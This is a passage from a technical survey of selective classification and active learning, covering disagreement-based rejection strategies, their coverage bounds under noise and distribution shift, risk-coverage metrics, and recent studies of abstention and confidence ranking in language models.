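For rectangles in the plane that contain at least half of the inputs, the bound on n̂ is about 185 at δ = 0.05, regardless of sample size. By the equivalence, it also limits θ, the rejection rate, and the number of labels CAL requests. The resulting label bound grows like k · log²k, whereas the best earlier bound grew like k³ · log²k.

### A teacher's examples

The quantity n̂ predates El-Yaniv and Wiener's work. In 1995, Goldman and Kearns studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs to show a learner so that only the intended classifier fits them. Other researchers extended this idea to learners that ask questions, and Hanneke brought it to active learning in 2007 as the extended teaching dimension. For a sample of m inputs, this dimension is the smallest number of labelled examples from the sample that determines the target's labels on the rest. A teacher of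 the temperature rule would show the warmest healthy patient and the coolest ill one, which are also the two examples in the compression set.

El-Yaniv and Wiener arrived at n̂ independently in 2010 and proved in 2012 that it is a special case of Hanneke's quantity. Hanneke had used the quantity for a different purpose, to bound the number of labels an active learner needs. That bound was larger than the later one from Wiener and colleagues by roughly a factor of the VC dimension.

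### Recent work on CAL

Recent papers on active learning still rely on CAL and θ. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) applies CAL to n points, each labeled according to which of k boxes in d dimensions contains it. If several points share a label, the learner can infer that label for every point in the smallest box around them. CAL then needs on the order of kd · log(n/(kd)) labels, which is optimal. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) uses θ to measure how much of the input space stays ambiguous, and identifies settings where θ grows only logarithmically for every distribution and target.

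For richer classes, it is hard to obtain any bound on θ. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound for decision trees. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) analyses NeuralCAL, a neural-network version of CAL whose label complexity depends on θ, but leaves a full analysis of θ for neural networks to future work.

### Learners that always answer

The quantity n̂ also helps explain how fast ordinary classifiers improve. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks a classifier with the fewest training errors, which in the realizable setting can be any member of the version space. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) asked how fast the average error of the worst such choice falls when the distribution stays fixed as the sample grows. El-Yaniv and Wiener's adversary could instead pick a new distribution for each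 sample size.

Hanneke and Xu proved that the error of ERM can fall at only four rates for a class that ERM can learn. The error falls exponentially for finite classes, at the rate 1/m for thresholds on the whole numbers, and at the rate (log m)/m for singletons and for linear classifiers in the plane. If the VC dimension is infinite, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

They used n̂ to prove the 1/m rate. A classifier from the version space errs only where classifiers in the version space disagree, so its average error, like the average rejection rate of CSS, is at most the average of n̂ divided by m + 1. Since n̂ never exceeds the star number around the target, the error falls like 1/m if that number is finite. The same rate holds even if the star number of F is infinite, as long as the star number of the version space becomes bounded after some number of examples.

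Their proof for finite classes also implies that, for any fixed distribution, there is a number k such that, after m examples, the disagreement region has positive probability in at most a fraction 2^(−⌊m/k⌋) of samples. In all other samples, CSS answers every input, apart from a set of probability zero, and never errs. The earlier limit on coverage for finite classes still holds, because k depends on the distribution, and an adversary who knows m can choose a distribution for which k is much larger than m.

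The distinction that n̂ helped to establish disappears once labels are noisy. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) studied how fast the gap between the learner's error and the lowest error in the class shrinks in the agnostic setting, and found only three possible rates. The gap still shrinks exponentially for finite classes. All infinite classes with a finite VC dimension, including thresholds and singletons on the whole numbers, now share a single rate, somewhat faster than 1/√m.

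## Noisy labels, changed test data and neural networks

When labels are noisy, no learner can guarantee zero error. If chance flips one diagnosis in ten at every temperature, any answer about any patient conflicts with the recorded diagnosis at least 10% of the time. CSS also stops working, because a sample with a healthy patient at 39 degrees and an ill one at 37 rules out every threshold and leaves the version space empty.

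In the agnostic setting, f\* is the classifier in F with the lowest true error. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) replaced the goal of zero error with a weaker one, that the learner should do at least as well as f\* on the inputs it answers. The paper's strategy meets a stronger condition, because the resulting classifier gives the same answer as f\* on every input it answers. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) made this condition the definition of a pointwise-competitive selective classifier.

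Without noise, f\* is always right, so a pointwise-competitive classifier never errs. When the labels are noisy, the classifier repeats any mistakes f\* makes on the inputs it answers. If f\* errs on 20% of those inputs, so does the classifier. Abstaining prevents errors caused by picking the wrong member of F, but not errors caused by noise or a poor choice of F.

### Agreement among the nearly best

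The 2011 strategy, later named LESS (low-error selective strategy), has three steps:

1. Find f̂, a classifier in F with the lowest training error.
2. Keep every classifier whose training error is at most τ above that of f̂.
3. Answer with f̂ where all the kept classifiers agree, and reject everything else.

The margin is

τ = 4 · √(2 · (v · ln(2em/v) + ln(8/δ)) / m)

where v is the VC dimension of F. By standard theory, training error and true error are likely to differ by at most τ/2 for both f\* and f̂. Since f\* has the lower true error of the two, its training error is at most τ above that of f̂, and step 2 keeps it. Wherever the kept classifiers agree, f̂ therefore answers as f\* would. This holds only with high probability, because an unlucky run of wrong labels can make f\* look bad.

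Coverage needs a further assumption. The kept classifiers all have nearly the same error rate as f\*, but two classifiers can err equally often and still disagree on many inputs. The Bernstein condition rules this out by requiring that a classifier with nearly the same error rate as f\* also give nearly the same answers. With R(f) for the error rate of f at full coverage, it says that for every f in F

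Pr(f(X) ≠ f\*(X)) ≤ β₁ · (R(f) − R(f\*))^β₂

where β₁ is at least 1 and β₂ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose again that chance flips 10% of the diagnoses. A threshold that disagrees with f\* on 5% of patients errs on 90% of those patients, where f\* errs on 10%, so its error rate is 4 percentage points higher. The condition holds with β₁ = 1.25 and β₂ = 1.

Under this condition, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the strategy is pointwise-competitive and

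Φ(f, g) ≥ 1 − β₁ · θ · (2τ)^β₂

where θ is the disagreement coefficient. Because τ shrinks roughly like 1/√m, the guaranteed rejection rate falls no faster than that, whereas without noise it can fall like 1/m. For thresholds with 10% of labels flipped, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a rejection rate of about 13%. Without noise, CSS would reject about two inputs in a million.

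### The disbelief index

As with CSS, the learner can check one input at a time. It finds f̂, then searches for the classifier with the lowest training error among those that give x the opposite label to f̂'s. The disbelief index D(x) is the difference between the two training errors, and LESS rejects x exactly when D(x) is at most τ.

Suppose the best threshold makes 6 errors on 100 patients. To call a patient at 39 degrees healthy, the learner needs a threshold above 39, and the best of those makes 20 errors, so D(x) = 0.14. For a patient at 37.9 degrees, a slightly different threshold reverses the prediction and makes 7 errors, so D(x) = 0.01. The data therefore give much stronger evidence for the first patient's prediction than for the second's. On noise-free data, CSS rejects an input exactly when D(x) = 0.

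Finding the linear classifier with the lowest training error is easy without noise but computationally intractable in general with it. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore approximated the index with support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a boundary by balancing low training error against a wide margin. They penalised errors heavily and added x to the training set with the opposite label and ten times the weight of all the other examples together. To reduce random variation, they took the median index over 11 random resamplings of the training set. They broke ties by distance from the boundary.

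They compared this ranking with the usual one, by distance from the boundary alone, on six medical datasets from the UCI repository. Each of 500 repetitions used 100 training and 200 test examples, except on Hepatitis, which had only 29 examples left for testing. With linear SVMs, the disbelief index gave lower error on five datasets and made no clear difference on Hepatitis. On the Pima diabetes data, ranking by disbelief reduced the error to zero, while ranking by distance never brought it below 8%, however many patients it rejected. The method is slow because every test point needs its own 11 SVMs.

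These experiments tested the ranking, not the guarantee. The Pima data describe each patient by eight numbers, so linear classifiers have VC dimension 9. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, τ is about 3.7. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so step 2 keeps every linear classifier and the strategy as stated rejects every patient.

More data would help only slowly. For linear classifiers, D(x) can't exceed 1/2, because a boundary through x classifies at least half of the training examples correctly if the learner chooses the better side to call positive. A small shift of the boundary then gives x either label. LESS therefore abstains on every point until τ falls below 1/2, which takes about 10,800 examples at VC dimension 9, while the whole Pima dataset has 768.

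The 2015 version left τ essentially unchanged. It completed the proof that the index test matches the strategy and reported gains on all six datasets for SVMs with curved boundaries. Its main theoretical addition was a way to extend noise-free results to noisy data. The disagreement coefficient depends on F, f\* and the distribution of inputs, but not on the noise. Wiener and El-Yaniv could therefore consider the same inputs labelled by f\*, bound n̂ in that noise-free case, and convert the result into a bound on θ for the noisy problem. This gave coverage guarantees for linear classifiers on mixtures of Gaussians and for axis-aligned rectangles, still under the Bernstein condition.

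### Coverage without the Bernstein condition

The Bernstein condition is hard to check, and it fails if two quite different classifiers tie for best. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, removed it. Their strategy, ILESS, works like LESS but uses a margin that narrows when the lowest training error is small. With high probability it is pointwise-competitive and its rejection rate is at most θ · R₀, where

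R₀ = 2R(f\*) + 11A/m + 6 · √(A · R(f\*)/m)

and A = 4v · ln(16em/(vδ)). If f\* makes no errors, only the middle term remains, and the rejection rate falls like 1/m up to a logarithm. For thresholds with a million noise-free examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.2%, compared with about 10% from the LESS formula.

With noise, the first term never vanishes. If f\* errs 10% of the time, the ILESS bound for thresholds at a million examples is about 44%, far worse than the 13% that the Bernstein condition gives for randomly flipped labels. Some of this loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv gave an example in which inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all have negative labels. F contains two classifiers, one that wrongly labels the lowest 5% of inputs positive and one that does the same to the highest 5%. They tie for best, and a learner can't tell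 from the data whether one is slightly better. A pointwise-competitive learner must therefore reject both ends, 10% of all inputs, no matter how many examples it has.

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv also proved a converse result, that θ must be small if any learner is pointwise-competitive with high probability and rejects little. Suppose a classifier h disagrees with f\* on an input z, but on at most a share 1/m of inputs overall. If f\* errs at most 1/m of the time, then with probability at least 1/16 all m training labels agree with h. When that happens, the learner cannot tell whether f\* or h is the best classifier, so it has to reject z. If the learner rarely rejects, there can therefore be few such inputs, and they make up the disagreement region that θ measures.

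Together, the two results extend the noise-free equivalence to noisy labels. A pointwise-competitive learner has a rejection rate of order R(f\*) + v/m exactly when θ(r) grows at most polylogarithmically in 1/r. Each property is also equivalent to an active version of ILESS requesting on the order of R(f\*) · m + v labels among m inputs. Both bounds hold up to logarithmic factors. Once noise dominates, the number of requests grows in proportion to m, so the exponential saving holds only while R(f\*) is small compared with the target accuracy.

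### When the test data change

All these coverage bounds assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The zero-error guarantee of CSS holds without this assumption. If f\* is in F and the training labels are right, CSS is correct wherever it answers, even on inputs that an adversary chose. But its coverage can fall sharply. If the clinic starts to receive only patients between 37.6 and 38.2 degrees, CSS answers none of them. When the guarantee of LESS holds, LESS also matches f\* on any new input it answers, but f\* was the best classifier for the old distribution and may be a poor one for the new.

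In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allowed a few errors so that the learner could reject fewer inputs. Their learner sees the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which to reject. It looks for classifiers that agree with f on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and rejects the test inputs on which they disagree. For noise-free labels and any class of VC dimension v, both the error on the test inputs and the rejection rate on inputs from the original distribution are of order √(v/n), up to logarithmic factors, with n training examples and n test inputs. The learner must see the test inputs first because an adversary who finds one mistake could otherwise repeat it indefinitely.

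In a clean-label attack, the adversary inserts extra inputs into a stream of examples, all with correct labels, and the learner may abstain on the extra inputs without penalty. Extra correct labels can only shrink the version space, so they never make CSS err or abstain more on the original inputs. For classes where CSS rejects nearly everything, other learners accept some mistakes in order to abstain less. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects parts of the original 2023 analysis and extends it to thresholds with noisy labels. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) establishes the best trade-off for noise-free labels when the adversary plans all insertions in advance. Over T rounds, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α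 and abstentions on original inputs to order v · T^(1−α), for any α from 0 up to 1, and for some classes no learner can do better.

### A threshold on a confidence score

None of these strategies carries over directly to large neural networks. Such a network can fit almost any labels on its training data, so forcing it to give x the opposite label adds little or no training error. The disbelief index would be close to zero nearly everywhere, and computing it would mean retraining the network for every input.

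Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, kept the pair (f, g), the definitions of coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve, but dropped the version space. Their f is an already trained network, and g accepts an input when a confidence score reaches a threshold. They returned to the kind of score that CSS had avoided, preferring the largest output of the network's softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1.

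The user chooses a maximum risk r\* and a tolerance δ. The algorithm takes m labelled examples that were not used in training, sorts them by confidence and runs a binary search for the lowest acceptable threshold. At each step it counts the errors among the answered examples and uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true selective risk. The bound requires no assumption about F, noise or the quality of the confidence score. A bad score lowers coverage, which is not guaranteed. The bound also applies only to the average over answered inputs, not to any single answer.

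The main test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the ResNet-50 network and δ = 0.001, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported these results on held-out images:

| Task | Maximum risk requested | Measured risk | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct label ranked first | 2% | 1.6% | 26% |
| Correct label ranked first | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |
| Correct label ranked first | 10% | 9.9% | 65% |
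| Correct label among the top five | 2% | 1.9% | 59% |
| Correct label among the top five | 5% | 4.6% | 88% |

These numbers were striking in 2017, but the claimed confidence of 99.9% was too high. For the 2% limit on the top-five task, the algorithm answered about 14,800 of its 25,000 labelled examples and got 1.81% of them wrong. The paper's own formula then gives a risk bound of about 2.3%, which is above the limit. The proof also treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search uses the same examples to choose it. Allowing for all 25,000 possible thresholds makes the method sound and raises the bound only slightly, to about 2.5%.

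Geifman and El-Yaniv left open how to train the classifier f and the selection function g together. They later did this with SelectiveNet (2019), which builds g into the network, but Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama noted in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) that it only marginally outperformed a simple confidence threshold.

### Scoring the whole curve

Researchers often reduce a risk-coverage curve to a single number, the area under it (AURC):

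AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. On a test set, one sorts the answers from most to least confident, computes the error rate of the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averages these rates. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the third most confident is wrong. The rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. If the wrong answer had come last, it would have been about 0.06.

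A lower AURC is better, but a model can achieve it by making fewer errors without getting any better at spotting them. The excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. Here the two values round to 0.15 and 0.06, and the difference between the unrounded values is about 0.08.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real models fall short of a perfect ranking. A model that is right on 90% of inputs could answer that 90% without error if it ranked the inputs perfectly. The paper names five sources of the gap: noisy labels, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores in the wrong order, random variation in finite samples, and practical problems such as imperfect training or changed test data. Its experiments on images gave evidence for each of the main causes. The gap widened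 with simpler networks, with noisier labels, and when a cancer detector was tested on images from a different hospital.

The theorem behind this list is weaker. As printed, its term for the model's limits can be zero even for a classifier that always picks the less likely label, and the inequality then fails. Replacing that term with the difference in probability between the most likely label and the chosen one fixes the inequality. But the noise and model terms then bound the gap by themselves, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the gap comes from bad ranking.

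Their more useful finding is that calibration can't move the curve unless it changes the order of the confidence scores. Calibration adjusts the scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If the order stays the same, the model answers the same inputs as before at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, a common method that can change the order slightly, improved calibration on the CIFAR-100 image dataset but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the inputs.

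### Language models in 2026

Researchers now use the same measures for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 524 questions to each of 20 models and asked them whether they would keep each answer and whether they would bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly every answer, and the few it withdrew were right just as often as those it kept, so abstaining barely improved its accuracy.

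DeepSeek-R1 was 85.3% accurate at full coverage but only 11.3% accurate on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence. The answers it withdrew were right 98.6% of the time, so reversing its confidence score would have given the best ranking of all 20 models. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than an inability to recognize its own errors. The two yes-or-no questions produce only four levels of confidence, so many answers tie, and the results at low coverage depend partly on how those ties are broken.

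Developers can also train a language model to say "I don't know", which makes g part of the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared this with a threshold on a separate confidence score, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared the risk of the two methods at the same coverage.

TruthRL, a method that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones but not abstentions, had lower risk than a threshold on the original model. The advantage came from better answers, as TruthRL was no better at choosing when to abstain. On average, 84.3% of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained were ones the original model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy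 and then applied a threshold to a score read from their internal activations, the average risk was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same coverage. The threshold also lets a user change the coverage after training, while TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

Training can also target the ranking. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for confident correct answers and penalised them for confident wrong ones, with weights taken from the AURC formula. These models had a better risk-coverage trade-off than models trained for accuracy alone or for both accuracy and calibration, including on tasks outside the training data.
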